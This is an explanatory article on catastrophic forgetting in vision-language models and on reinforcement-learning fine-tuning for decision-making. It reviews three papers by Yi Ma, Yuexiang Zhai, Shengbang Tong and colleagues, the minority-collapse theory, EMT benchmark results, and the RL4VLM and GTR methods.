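# Yi Ma and colleagues on catastrophic forgetting and reinforcement learning in vision-language models

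## What is catastrophic forgetting, and why did the authors expect it in vision-language models?

Catastrophic forgetting is a sharp loss of earlier abilities in a neural network after training on new data. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described it in 1989. In the classic case, a network learns to recognise one group of objects, then trains on a second group without further examples of the first, and its accuracy on the first group drops sharply. The underlying problem is that a system has to change to learn but also has to keep what it has already learned, which neuroscientists call the stability-plasticity dilemma. Tong, Dai and colleagues (2022) write in *Incremental Learning of Structured Memory via Closed-Loop Transcription* that animal brains do not seem to suffer from catastrophic forgetting.

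Forgetting takes a different form in foundation models, the large pre-trained networks that developers adapt to particular uses. *Model-Dowser* (2026) notes that the original training data for these models is often unknown or unavailable, and that forgetting appears as a loss of generalisation after fine-tuning on one task. The work described below concerns this form of forgetting in vision-language models (VLMs), language models that also take images as input.

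### The three papers

Between 2023 and 2025, Yi Ma, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley and the University of Hong Kong, published three related papers on fine-tuning vision-language models. Only Yuexiang Zhai and Shengbang Tong co-authored all three with him.

In the first paper, *Investigating the Catastrophic Forgetting in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2023), Zhai, Tong and colleagues asked whether VLMs can still classify images as well as the vision networks inside them. Zhai and co-author Mu Cai did the work as interns at Cruise, a self-driving car company. The proceedings version appeared at the Conference on Parsimony and Learning in January 2024. The team thanked Sergey Levine, a Berkeley researcher in reinforcement learning, in the acknowledgements for early discussion.

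Levine is an author of the second paper, *Fine-Tuning Large Vision-Language Models as Decision-Making Agents via Reinforcement Learning* (NeurIPS 2024), which Zhai also led. Its method, RL4VLM, trains a VLM to act in games and simulated households. According to the contribution statement, Ma and Levine inspired Zhai to start the project. The authors were concerned that supervised training may fail to teach decisions that take many steps, because it uses datasets collected in advance, without any interaction. They do not list forgetting among their reasons in the introduction, and they cite the 2023 paper as one of several earlier evaluations of VLMs.

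The link to the third paper, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, ICML 2025), is more direct. It uses a training framework similar to RL4VLM's, and a new card game based on one of RL4VLM's tasks, to compare supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning when the rules or the images change.

Ma and Tong had already worked together on forgetting in smaller networks. Tong and colleagues' method stores only a mean and a covariance for each learned class, and constrains the network to preserve the features of old classes while it learns a new one. It beat the previous best average accuracy on the CIFAR-10 image dataset by 5.8%, though Tong and colleagues conceded that memory of earlier classes "inevitably degrades" as more arrive. Ma also gave a long interview to Machine Learning Street Talk in December 2025, *The Mathematical Foundations of Intelligence* (2025), but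 the episode description presents it as a conversation about his book, his general theory of intelligence and the gap between memorisation and abstraction, not about these three papers.

### How a vision-language model is built, and what fine-tuning changes

The 2023 experiments centre on LLaVA, an open-source VLM with three parts. A vision encoder g, a copy of OpenAI's CLIP network, turns an image X into a vector of numerical features, Z = g(X). An adapter layer, in this version of LLaVA a single matrix W, maps those features into the space the language model uses for words, giving H = W·Z. The language model then receives H and the embedded text of the user's question, and writes an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

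Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce given example answers. For an answer with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the training procedure lowers the cross-entropy loss

−Σₜ log p(yₜ | image, question, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

which is small when the model gives high probability to each token of the example. An SFT example for an image dataset might pair a photograph and the question "What is the object in the image?" with the answer "The object is an airplane."

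In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own output and the environment returns a reward, with no example answer to copy. In RL4VLM, a small program extracts an action from the model's text, such as "stand" in a game of blackjack, and passes it to the game. An algorithm called PPO then adjusts the model's weights to raise the expected total reward. In both the 2024 and the 2025 paper, the authors ran SFT first and started RL from the resulting model, because a model that does not follow the required output format gets little usable reward.

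SFT and RL differ in the training signal. Which weights the signal may change is a separate choice. Zhai and colleagues tried two options on LLaVA in 2023, both with SFT, and kept the vision encoder frozen in each:

- Linear fine-tuning changes only the adapter layer W.
- LoRA fine-tuning changes the adapter layer and also adds small trainable matrices to the language model. The language model's original weights stay fixed, but the additions alter what it computes.

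Ma and colleagues lacked the resources to train the whole language model. LoRA needs far fewer, but it does not by itself prevent forgetting, because the weights it adds change the model's behavior even though the original weights remain.

### Three senses of robustness

It is easy to say that a fine-tuned model is or is not "robust", and the word covers at least three different properties here.

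Catastrophic forgetting, the subject of the 2023 paper, is a model's loss of old skills after fine-tuning. Researchers test for it by comparing the fine-tuned model with an earlier or simpler version.

A model may also cope with rules or images that differ from those in its training. Chu and colleagues trained models on a card game in which the jack, queen and king all count as 10, then tested them with the values 11, 12 and 13. They also trained models on black suits and tested them on red ones. A model that fails such a test may never have had the skill, so failure does not necessarily mean that it has forgotten anything.

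Finally, a model may keep its safe behaviour, for example by still refusing harmful requests after someone fine-tunes it for another purpose. None of the three papers measures this. Zhai and colleagues (2023) come closest, suggesting that future work could use similar evaluations to examine bias towards unsafe outputs.

### The theoretical argument: minority collapse

Zhai and his co-authors argued that fine-tuning would cause forgetting, starting from the geometry of image classifiers.

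The last layer of a classifier has one weight vector for each class. To classify an image, the network computes a feature vector, multiplies it by each class's weight vector, and picks the class with the highest score. In 2020 Vardan Papyan, X. Y. Han and David Donoho reported a pattern they named neural collapse in networks trained for a long time on balanced data. The features of all the images in a class converge towards their mean. The class means become equally distant from their common centre, and the angles between them, measured from that centre, become equal and as large as possible. For K classes, the cosine of each angle is −1/(K−1), which gives an angle of about 96 degrees for ten classes. Each weight vector lines up with the mean of its own class, measured from the same centre.

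In *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*, Fang, He and colleagues (2021) studied what happens when the data is unbalanced. A full network is too complicated to analyse, so they kept only the last layer and treated the feature vectors feeding into it as free variables. The simplified problem is to choose weight vectors w and features h that minimise the average cross-entropy loss, subject to a limit on the average squared length of each.

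Suppose that some classes are common and others rare, and let R be the number of examples in each common class divided by the number in each rare class. Fang and colleagues proved that at any global minimum of the simplified problem, for any two rare classes j and k,

wⱼ − wₖ → 0 as R → ∞.

The weight vectors of the rare classes converge to one vector, so the classifier gives those classes equal probabilities for every image. The researchers called this minority collapse. It happens because the common classes dominate the loss. The total length of the vectors is limited, and minimising the loss uses that length to push the common classes apart, while the angles between the rare ones shrink to zero.

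The proof covers only the limit as R goes to infinity, but in numerical solutions the collapse was complete at a finite R. It also occurred in real networks. A ResNet18, a standard image classifier, reached it at R = 5000 when trained on CIFAR-10 with seven common and three rare classes.

Zhai and colleagues applied this to fine-tuning by treating a class that appears in the pre-training data but not in the fine-tuning data as a rare class with zero examples, which makes R infinite. By the theorem, the weight vectors of all such classes converge, so the model can no longer tell these classes apart and has forgotten them.

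The first step is reasonable. Without examples of a class, nothing in the loss rewards a high score for it, and training pushes its score down on every image. Fang and colleagues also found that repeating the rare examples can help. At R = 1000, doing so raised one network's accuracy on the rare classes of FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images, from 20.30% to 57.22%. Someone who fine-tunes without any of the old data can't use this method.

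The second step is weaker. The theorem describes the global minima of what Fang and colleagues themselves call "a dramatic simplification" of a neural network, not the path that training takes. Fine-tuning begins from a network that already separates the old classes well, and it usually stops after a few passes through the data. We cannot tell from the theorem how far the weights have moved towards collapse by then.

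The authors extend the argument to VLMs even more loosely, by analogy. A language model does not choose from a fixed list of ten or a hundred objects, so they propose to treat each next token as a class, the preceding text as the input and the whole vocabulary as the list of classes. They conclude that one should expect forgetting whenever the pre-training and fine-tuning data cover different material. The analogy cannot hold literally in linear fine-tuning, because the language model's output layer is frozen and its token vectors cannot converge. The argument also does not depend on model size, which seems to matter a good deal. *Improving Multimodal Large Language Models Using Continual Learning* (2024) cites forgetting of 87.3% in the 12-billion-parameter version of PaLM-E, a VLM from Google, against 3.9% in the 562-billion-parameter version.

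### Two preliminary experiments

Before testing VLMs, the authors looked for forgetting in two simpler kinds of network. They used four image datasets throughout: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes), and CIFAR-100 and *mini*Imagenet (photographs in a hundred classes each).

They first trained a ResNet18 on half of the classes in each dataset for 100 epochs (full passes through the data), then on the other half for another 100. Accuracy on the first half fell rapidly to zero on all four datasets once the second stage began. The authors measured accuracy on the training images because the theory concerns the training loss.

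Restarting the optimiser and the learning rate at the start of the second stage made almost no difference. Using a fresh classifier layer for that stage reduced forgetting somewhat on MNIST, but forgetting stayed much the same on CIFAR-100 and *mini*Imagenet. This doesn't fit well with an explanation based on the classifier's weight vectors, and it suggests that the layers underneath were changing too.

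The fall to zero agrees with the theory but is not a close test of it. On CIFAR-10, the first half contains five classes. If their weight vectors had merely become identical, a network choosing among those five would still be right about one time in five. A score of zero means that the network was assigning the old images to the new classes. Fang and colleagues also saw many errors of this kind in their experiments. A test for minority collapse itself would measure the angles between the weight vectors, as Fang and colleagues did, but the 2023 paper reports only accuracy.

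The second experiment used CLIP, which is closer to a VLM. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, and it classifies an image by finding the label text, such as "a photo of a dog", whose features best match the image's. It can do this for labels it was never specifically trained on. The authors fine-tuned the ViT-L-14 version, which LLaVA uses as its vision encoder, on each dataset in turn and tested it on all four.

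| Fine-tuning of CLIP | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | *mini*Imagenet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.41% | 95.36% | 76.05% | 78.49% |
| MNIST, 5 epochs | 99.84% | 11.80% | 2.93% | 1.00% |
| CIFAR-10, 5 epochs | 17.40% | 99.65% | 46.21% | 27.13% |
| CIFAR-100, 5 epochs | 70.92% | 91.55% | 98.33% | 62.58% |
| *mini*Imagenet, 5 epochs | 72.90% | 89.24% | 65.70% | 98.59% |
| MNIST, 15 epochs | 99.76% | 9.18% | 0.99% | 1.00% |
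| CIFAR-10, 15 epochs | 9.87% | 99.41% | 11.04% | 5.67% |
| CIFAR-100, 15 epochs | 39.64% | 85.85% | 99.27% | 46.64% |
| *mini*Imagenet, 15 epochs | 30.93% | 87.18% | 56.39% | 98.95% |

Every fine-tuned model scored lower than the original on every dataset it had not trained on, but the size of the drop varied. Five epochs of training on MNIST lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy from 95.36% to 11.80%, close to the 10% expected from random guessing, while five epochs on CIFAR-100 lowered it only to 91.55%. Longer training made nearly all of the drops larger.

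The minority-collapse argument does not explain this spread. It distinguishes only between classes present in the fine-tuning data and classes absent from it, and the CIFAR-10 classes are absent from both MNIST and CIFAR-100. The difference presumably depends on how much the new images resemble the old ones and how varied they are. CLIP also has no independently trained weight vector for each class, since its text encoder produces the class vectors from the labels. The authors say they fine-tuned the vision encoder. If the text encoder stayed fixed, the class vectors could not have converged on one another, and the damage must have been in the image features. In the LLaVA experiments the vision encoder is frozen, so any further forgetting there has to come from the adapter layer or the language model.

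## Do vision-language models lose the ability to classify images when they are fine-tuned?

They can, but how much they lose depends heavily on the training settings and on how researchers score the answers. Part of the apparent loss of knowledge is a change in how the model words its replies.

### The EMT test

Zhai and colleagues built a test called EMT (Evaluating MulTimodality), which treats a VLM as an image classifier. It has four steps:

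1. Take an image from a labelled dataset, such as a CIFAR-10 photograph of an airplane.
2. Give the VLM the image with a prompt that lists every label. For CIFAR-10, the prompt asks what the object is and tells the model to answer with a single object from the ten class names.
3. Collect the answer, which is free text. The model may reply with one word, write a sentence or ignore the list.
4. Send the answer and the correct label to GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, and ask whether the prediction is correct, yes or no.

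The VLM's accuracy is the share of its answers that get a yes. The authors compare this accuracy with that of the VLM's vision encoder on the same dataset.

GPT-3.5 can handle many different phrasings, but it also has to classify borderline cases. For example, one *mini*Imagenet class is "African hunting dog", and the authors admit that it is hard to say whether "dog" should count as correct.

### Open-source models against their encoders

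The team first ran EMT on four families of open-source VLMs without any further training. These are the results on two of the four datasets:

| VLM | CIFAR-10, VLM | CIFAR-10, its encoder | CIFAR-100, VLM | CIFAR-100, its encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-7b | 56.71% | 95.39% | 34.53% | 76.04% |
| LLaVA-13b | 67.67% | 95.39% | 44.79% | 76.04% |
| Otter | 78.11% | 95.39% | 57.63% | 76.04% |
| InstructBLIP-7b | 94.95% | 89.72% | 17.00% | 78.86% |
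| InstructBLIP-13b | 88.72% | 89.72% | 17.70% | 78.86% |
| LENS | 12.97% | 88.17% | 0.03% | 85.09% |

InstructBLIP-7b beat its encoder on CIFAR-10. Every other VLM score was lower than the encoder's, including all of those on MNIST and *mini*Imagenet.

Zhai and colleagues describe these gaps as catastrophic forgetting, which assumes that the VLMs could once do these tasks. But CLIP classifies images with the help of its own text encoder, which LLaVA does not use. LLaVA's language model has to learn from other data which words go with which image features, and Zhai and colleagues point out that the VLMs' training data did not include these four classification tasks.

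LENS had the lowest score on every dataset, but forgetting cannot be the cause, because LENS connects a frozen language model to separate vision modules without fine-tuning on images and text. Shown an orchid, a dolphin, a mushroom, a girl and a boy from CIFAR-100, it answered "bird" each time. The authors suspect that its language model, Flan-T5, is weaker than the LLaMA models in the other VLMs.

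Later work on LLaVA-1.5 suggests that much of the gap comes from a skill the model never learned. Zhang, Unell and colleagues (2024), in *Why are Visually-Grounded Language Models Bad at Image Classification?*, tested the model on ImageNet, a dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes. When they asked the 7-billion-parameter version what was in each picture, without listing the labels, the correct name appeared in 22.8% of its answers. They then trained a linear classifier on the numerical features from the model's last layer. This classifier was right 77.1% of the time, against 85.2% for one trained on the features of LLaVA's CLIP encoder, so most of the information needed to classify the images was still present in the language model's last layer.

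The jump from 22.8% to 77.1% overstates how much better the model could have done if queried differently, because the linear classifier was trained on labelled ImageNet pictures and could choose only among the 1,000 classes. The best method without extra training scored each class name by the probability the model gave it, corrected for the name's probability without the image, and reached 47.6%.

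Zhang and colleagues traced the rest of the gap to training data. LLaVA-1.5 scored 82.7% on classes named more than 10,000 times in its training data and 3.0% on classes named fewer than ten times. CLIP's accuracy on the same classes did not follow this pattern. When they fine-tuned only the adapter on ImageNet, accuracy rose to 85.7%.

The gap also depends on the quality of the test labels. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, relabelled the validation images for 625 ImageNet classes, because many had wrong labels or showed several objects. The accuracy of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, rose from 76.40% with the old labels to 82.36% with the new ones. EVA-02, a conventional classifier trained on ImageNet, stayed at about 90%, so its lead over GPT-4o shrank from 13.7 points to 7.7.

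### Fine-tuning LLaVA on one dataset

The second half of the 2023 study is a better test of forgetting, because it compares the same VLM before and after fine-tuning. Zhai and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA on each dataset separately for up to three epochs. They used adapter-only training in some runs and LoRA in others. Here are the EMT scores of LLaVA-7b after one epoch:

| Fine-tuning of LLaVA-7b | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | *mini*Imagenet |
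|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.96% | 56.71% | 34.53% | 14.12% |
| MNIST, adapter | 97.21% | 9.20% | 10.38% | 5.88% |
| CIFAR-10, adapter | 20.45% | 90.54% | 47.34% | 34.90% |
| CIFAR-100, adapter | 26.16% | 64.54% | 72.94% | 33.86% |
| *mini*Imagenet, adapter | 0.67% | 49.46% | 38.07% | 68.69% |
| MNIST, LoRA | 98.52% | 11.41% | 0.57% | 0.28% |
| CIFAR-10, LoRA | 0.01% | 89.92% | 0.44% | 15.58% |
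| CIFAR-100, LoRA | 0.01% | 3.29% | 84.46% | 13.17% |
| *mini*Imagenet, LoRA | 0.01% | 8.04% | 4.78% | 88.77% |

The team tested on a random 20% of the training images. The high scores on the dataset used for fine-tuning therefore come from images the model had already seen and do not measure how well it would classify new ones. This matters less for forgetting, which is measured on the other three datasets.

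Some scores on those other datasets went up. Training only the adapter on CIFAR-10 for one epoch raised CIFAR-100 accuracy from 34.53% to 47.34% and more than doubled accuracy on *mini*Imagenet. The authors attribute this to early training improving the match between image features and words. They also write that one epoch on any of the three colour datasets helped with the other two, but in their results, training on *mini*Imagenet lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy from 56.71% to 49.46%.

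The gains shrank or disappeared with more training. By the third epoch on CIFAR-10, the adapter-only model's accuracy on CIFAR-100 had fallen to 36.24%, slightly above where it started. The model trained on CIFAR-100 fell from 64.54% to 31.54% on CIFAR-10, well below the original LLaVA.

Fine-tuning with LoRA usually did much more damage than training the adapter alone, and the damage appeared within one epoch. CIFAR-100 accuracy fell to 0.44% after training on CIFAR-10. The larger LLaVA-13b did not always follow this pattern. After three epochs on MNIST, it scored 38.09% on CIFAR-10 with LoRA and 22.63% with adapter training alone.

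### What the wrong answers look like

Several of these scores are worse than random guessing. Picking digits at random would get about 10% on MNIST, but three of the LoRA models got 0.01%. They must have been giving answers other than digits.

In one of the paper's examples, LLaVA-7b responded to a picture of an airplane with "The airplane is 8" after LoRA training on MNIST. The model had recognised the airplane but added a digit, as if the picture came from MNIST.

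LoRA training on CIFAR-10 produced a different kind of error, in which the model described *mini*Imagenet images sensibly but with CIFAR-10 labels. CIFAR-10 has a class for dogs but none for particular breeds. When the authors tested the model after three epochs, it called 94.64% of the French bulldogs "dog". It called aircraft carriers "ship" 75.21% of the time and "airplane" the rest.

The format of the training examples may have encouraged this. They included a question about what the object was but no list of labels, whereas the EMT prompt includes the same question followed by a list. Fine-tuning therefore didn't reward the model for using such a list, and the model could do very well during fine-tuning by always answering with one of the names it had just learned.

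### How the scoring changes the result

Zhai and colleagues also rescored the LLaVA-7b models using CLIP's text encoder. They turned each answer and every label in the dataset into vectors, then took the label nearest to the answer as the model's prediction. This method counts "The airplane is 8" as "airplane", whereas GPT-3.5 marks it wrong.

The table shows accuracy before and after three epochs of fine-tuning under each method.

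| Fine-tuning | Tested on | Scored by GPT-3.5 | Scored by CLIP text matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, adapter | CIFAR-10 | 56.71% → 9.26% | 68.10% → 80.87% |
| MNIST, LoRA | CIFAR-10 | 56.71% → 7.03% | 68.10% → 61.95% |
| CIFAR-10, LoRA | CIFAR-100 | 34.53% → 3.06% | 44.87% → 6.06% |
| CIFAR-10, LoRA | *mini*Imagenet | 14.12% → 17.90% | 28.35% → 6.79% |
| CIFAR-100, LoRA | CIFAR-10 | 56.71% → 2.47% | 68.10% → 41.06% |

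In the first row, the same fine-tuning run loses 47 points under one method and gains almost 13 under the other. The answers must have contained a lot of correct information about the pictures for text matching to reach 80.87%. The model could still recognise CIFAR-10 objects, but it no longer followed the instruction to reply with only one label. This is still a failure for someone who needs a usable label, but it is not a loss of knowledge about the objects.

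The early gains from adapter training also look smaller when accuracy is measured by text matching. After one epoch on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 accuracy is 45.43%, barely above the original 44.87%, and *mini*Imagenet accuracy is slightly below its original level. Much of the improvement measured with GPT-3.5 may therefore have come from clearer answers rather than better recognition.

Some models still score poorly under text matching. After LoRA training on CIFAR-10, accuracy on CIFAR-100 collapses whether it is measured by text matching or by GPT-3.5. On *mini*Imagenet the two methods again give different results, but this time accuracy is higher under GPT-3.5. This is probably because GPT-3.5 sometimes accepts "dog" for a particular breed, while text matching has to assign "dog" to one of many breeds and usually picks the wrong one.

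The authors conclude that forgetting is similar under both methods and that neither is better in general. The first conclusion is too strong for the MNIST runs. It is fair for the CIFAR-10 runs, but we cannot tell from the answers alone whether a model that says "dog" could still distinguish a French bulldog from a Saluki. A linear classifier on the model's internal features, like the one Zhang and colleagues trained, would test this more directly.

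The scoring method still affects measured accuracy in newer models. Kisel and colleagues listed all 1,000 ImageNet labels in the prompt for LLaVA-OneVision, a 2024 successor to LLaVA, and measured 43.40% accuracy when they counted every answer outside the list as wrong. Accuracy rose to 52.66% when they matched those answers to the nearest label, and to 62.00% when they left the list out of the prompt and matched every answer this way.

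### Superficial and essential forgetting

In *SEFE*, Chen, Cong and colleagues (2025) named the two kinds of failure. In superficial forgetting, later training changes the style of a model's answers so that they no longer fit the format the question requires, although the model may still have the knowledge. For example, it might answer a multiple-choice question with a word when the prompt asks for a letter. In essential forgetting, the answer has the right format but is factually wrong, which they take as a sign that the knowledge is gone.

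They trained LLaVA-1.5 with LoRA on eight tasks in a row. By the end, accuracy on a task had fallen by an average of 28.62 points from its level just after the model learned that task. When they rewrote 20% of each task's training data into other answer styles, such as yes-or-no questions and short explanations, the drop shrank to 20.26 points. When they also penalised changes to the weights that had mattered most for earlier tasks, it shrank to 10.45 points.

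So varied answer styles removed a little under a third of the loss. That share is only a rough estimate of how much of the loss was superficial, since Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the rewritten data may also help the model retain some knowledge. Most of the loss remained, and protecting particular weights reduced it further, so answer style does not seem to account for all of it.

Some forgetting reverses when a model is later trained on something else. In *How To Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills?*, Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned LLaVA-OneVision on five skills one after another: identifying birds, counting objects, answering medical questions, reading text and telling the time. After each stage, they measured the model's average score on eight general benchmarks not used in training. When all the weights were trainable, learning to count lowered this average from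 0.76 to 0.63, and training on medical questions then brought it back up to 0.74.

Training on pathology questions probably did not reteach the model to read charts and documents. The researchers argue that learning to count had biased the model towards numbers. They asked it to caption ordinary photographs and measured how much probability it gave to number words at each step. Across training methods and stages, models with a stronger bias towards numbers did worse on the general benchmarks, with a rank correlation of −0.84. After learning to count, one model described a pair of knitted boots by saying how many there were. After training on the pathology questions, it described them normally again, and the bias towards numbers weakened.

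The recovery was partial and temporary. After all five tasks, training every weight had lowered the average score on general benchmarks by 27.4 points, averaged over three task orders. Some of this drop may reflect a new bias from the last task, but Zhu and colleagues did not separate that from lost knowledge.

### Which training choices prevent the loss?

In the same experiments, the damage depended strongly on which weights the researchers trained. When they trained only the attention projections, the parts of the language model that control how it combines information from different tokens, scores on the general benchmarks fell by just 0.6 points over the five tasks. The model still gained an average of 24.9 points on each new skill as it learned it, compared with 29.9 when they trained every weight. Training only the adapter lowered the general scores by only 1.3 points, but the model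 learned very little.

Forgetting also depends on the task. When Zhu and colleagues trained every weight on bird identification alone, accuracy on birds rose by 37.0 points and scores on the general benchmarks did not fall. So fine-tuning a VLM on image classification does not always cause forgetting, even without LoRA or frozen layers. The bird questions were multiple-choice, with the options in the prompt, so reading the options still helped the model answer correctly.

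Learning rate, the size of each training step, can make an even larger difference. In *Fine-tuning MLLMs Without Forgetting Is Easier Than You Think*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained all the language-model weights of Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a VLM from Alibaba, on ImageNet recast as multiple-choice questions. At a learning rate of 1e-5 (0.00001), accuracy on benchmarks with new kinds of questions and images fell by 33.64 points. At 1e-6, a tenth of that rate, it fell by 1.51 points. Accuracy on ImageNet itself was almost the same, at 91.56% with the higher rate and 91.37% with the lower one.

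This is strong evidence that fine-tuning on a narrow dataset need not destroy other skills. It also counts against a simple reading of the minority-collapse argument, which predicts the same end point for both learning rates.

Even at the lower rate, fine-tuning probably hurt the model's performance on ImageWikiQA. In this 2024 test by Zhang and colleagues, the model sees familiar ImageNet objects and must answer factual questions about them, such as where guinea pigs come from. Li and colleagues report two conflicting results. In their summary table, the model improves by 1.06 points after fine-tuning, but in their detailed discussion, its score falls from 53.35% to 42.95%. The fall is probably the correct result, because their follow-up experiments start from it.

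In one of those experiments, they replaced a wrong option in each question with the name of the object in the picture. For a question about the guinea pig's native region, "guinea pig" might be one of the four choices. The original model's accuracy dropped by about 11 points, while the fine-tuned model's fell from 42.95% to 5.55% because it kept choosing the object's name whatever the question was.

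This habit does not fit neatly into either of Chen and colleagues' categories. The model gives a letter, as the prompt asks, and the letter is wrong, which would make this essential forgetting. But the model seems to get it wrong because it is still answering the question it was trained on, not because it has forgotten where guinea pigs live.

Mixing other tasks into the fine-tuning data fixed the problem. Li and colleagues found that when general instruction data made up half of the training examples, the ImageWikiQA score improved markedly and the ImageNet score fell by about one point. Zhang and colleagues saw the same effect earlier in LLaVA-1.5, whose ImageWikiQA score fell from 38.0% to 30.6% after training on ImageNet alone but rose to 49.8% when they added LLaVA's original instruction data. The extra examples do not need to show the same objects. Adding questions about text on book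 covers also helped Qwen, while adding more classification questions, about photographs of flowers, made little difference.

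## Can reinforcement learning train a vision-language model to act?

Reinforcement learning worked on short games but not on longer ones. In the 2024 paper, it raised a VLM's average success rate on four card and number games from 18.4% to 45.5%, but the success rate on Points24, the hardest of the four, stayed below 3%. Other researchers later found that the same method can make a model lose the skill it already has at Points24, and they changed the method to prevent this.

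### Why not use supervised fine-tuning alone?

When a model acts in several steps, each choice changes the situation it faces next. So Zhai and colleagues (2024) doubted that SFT on data collected in advance would be enough, because if the examples cover too few situations, the model may not learn how to act in the others.

Their training data for Points24 has a gap of this kind. The player sees four cards and builds a formula equal to 24, adding one number or symbol at a time. A solver program produced 50,000 examples for SFT, and 24 was still reachable in every one. In the game, some hands have no solution, and a model can make a solvable hand unsolvable by picking a wrong number. The SFT data doesn't include these positions, but during RL the model reaches them by playing and receives rewards or penalties for what it does there.

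### How RL4VLM works

The training loop has five steps:

1. The model receives an image and a prompt, which together form the state. The prompt describes the task, lists the legal actions and asks for a response in a fixed format.
2. The model writes a chain of thought followed by an action.
3. A program extracts the action by looking for the keyword "action". If it finds no legal action, it chooses one at random so that training can continue.
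4. The environment returns a reward and the next image.
5. After 512 or 1,024 steps on each GPU, depending on the task, PPO uses the collected responses and rewards to update the model. The updated model then collects new data.

One example is EZPoints, an easier version of Points24 with two cards and a target of 12. Suppose the cards are 7 and 5, and the formula so far is "5". In a good response, the model names both cards, states that 5 + 7 = 12 and gives "+" as the action. The game adds the plus sign to the formula and returns a reward of 0. The model earns 10 points when it completes a correct formula with "=", and loses 1 point for an illegal move or a wrong formula. The reward depends only on the action, so a model that misreads the cards but makes the right move gets the same reward as one that reads them correctly.

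PPO, short for proximal policy optimisation, makes an action more likely if it led to more reward than expected, and less likely if it led to less. A small network attached to the VLM estimates the expected reward in each state. The amount by which an action beats or misses this estimate is its advantage, A. PPO also uses the ratio between the action's probability now and its probability when the model chose it:

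r = new probability / old probability.

The algorithm adjusts the weights to raise the average of

min(r·A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A),

where the clip function moves any r outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε to the nearest end of that range. With the usual ε of 0.2, a good action adds nothing more to this average once its probability has risen by 20%. This limits how far one batch of games can change the model.

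### Why the reasoning counts for less than the action

PPO needs a probability for each action, but a VLM produces text. One obvious solution is to add up the log-probabilities of all the tokens in the response. The trouble is that the reasoning is much longer than the action and dominates the sum. On Points24, the average log-probability was −37.6 for the reasoning and 0.0 for the action text. Zhai and colleagues therefore multiplied the reasoning part by a factor λ between 0 and 1:

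log π(action) = λ × log p(reasoning) + log p(action text | reasoning).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an update raises the log-probability of the reasoning by 0.5 and leaves that of the action text unchanged. With λ = 1, the PPO ratio is e^0.5, or about 1.65, far above the usual limit of 1.2. With λ = 0.3, it is e^0.15, or about 1.16, which is within the limit. So without λ, a fairly small change in the probability of the reasoning can push the ratio past PPO's limit.

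A very small λ causes a different problem because it removes most of the training signal from the model's reasoning. A log-probability of 0.0 means that the action is almost certain once the reasoning is written, so the model effectively chooses its action while it reasons. On NumberLine, the simplest of the games, training worked with λ between 0.3 and 0.5 but failed at 0.7 or above and at 0.1 or below. The main experiments used 0.5 for the card and number games and 0.2 for ALFWorld, a simulated household.

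### What the model learned

Zhai and colleagues started from LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B and fine-tuned a separate copy for each task, first with one epoch of SFT and then with RL. The RL stage trained the vision encoder, the adapter and the language model together, using LoRA for each. It lasted 15,000 steps on the card and number games and 5,000 on ALFWorld.

In NumberLine, the model moves a number between 0 and 5 to a target by adding or subtracting one. In blackjack, it decides whether to take another card. In ALFWorld, it follows instructions such as putting a cool mug in a cabinet. The table shows success rates in percent.

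| Method | NumberLine | EZPoints | Points24 | Blackjack | Average of the four games | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 24.8 | 23.0 | 2.6 | 23.1 | 18.4 | 17.7 |
| RL4VLM | 89.4 | 50.0 | 2.3 | 40.2 | 45.5 | 21.7 |
| RL4VLM without chain of thought | 26.9 | 29.9 | 0 | 40.4 | 24.3 | 16.3 |
| RL with a small network on CLIP features | 87.1 | 0 | 0 | 38.8 | 31.5 | 0 |
| GPT-4V | 65.5 | 10.5 | 0 | 25.5 | 25.4 | 19.4 |
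| Gemini | 82.5 | 2.0 | 0 | 30.0 | 28.6 | 13.5 |

The RL scores are the highest points on training curves averaged over four runs, so they are somewhat inflated. This matters little for NumberLine but could account for part of the four-point gain on ALFWorld. That gain was also uneven. Success at cooling an object and putting it away rose from 0% to 18.8%, while success on tasks with two objects fell from 28.6% to 18.0%.

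Chain of thought made a large difference on NumberLine and EZPoints and none on blackjack. NumberLine does not require written reasoning, since a small network with no language model reached 87.1% using the same RL algorithm, but the VLM seems to need to write the two numbers down before it can compare them. EZPoints is better evidence that a language model helps, because the small network never solved it.

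The wins over GPT-4V and Gemini date from tests in March 2024 and did not last long. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *GTR* that GPT-4o scored 100% on NumberLine and 79% on EZPoints without any training on the games.

Zhai and colleagues did not test whether the trained models kept their general skills. All the scores come from the tasks the models trained on, so we cannot tell from this work whether RL causes less forgetting than SFT.

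### Thought collapse

Zhai and colleagues attribute most failures on Points24 to misread cards or faulty reasoning. In one example, the cards were 2, 8, 5 and a jack. The model read them as 10, 10, 5 and 9, then correctly calculated that 10 + 10 − 5 + 9 = 24.

Wei and colleagues found that RL itself was making the reasoning worse. As training on Points24 went on, the model's reasoning became less varied, until it wrote that it should add a 10 to the formula whatever the cards were. It then chose 10 even when this was illegal. They called this thought collapse. Thought collapse also happened in a 13-billion-parameter model and when they doubled training to 30,000 steps. It was rare in the easier card and number games, which usually take no more than five steps.

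They blame the reward, which depends only on the action. In a short game, good reasoning often leads to a reward soon, but in Points24 a correct formula can take more than ten steps. The model therefore rarely gets a positive reward, and training does little to keep its reasoning accurate.

Their method, Guided Thought Reinforcement (GTR), adds direct training on the reasoning. At each step, GPT-4o checks whether the model has read the cards correctly and whether its plan makes sense. GPT-4o can run a program that finds every valid formula, and it rewrites the reasoning if it finds a mistake. The model then trains on the corrected reasoning with SFT, while PPO trains its choice of actions.

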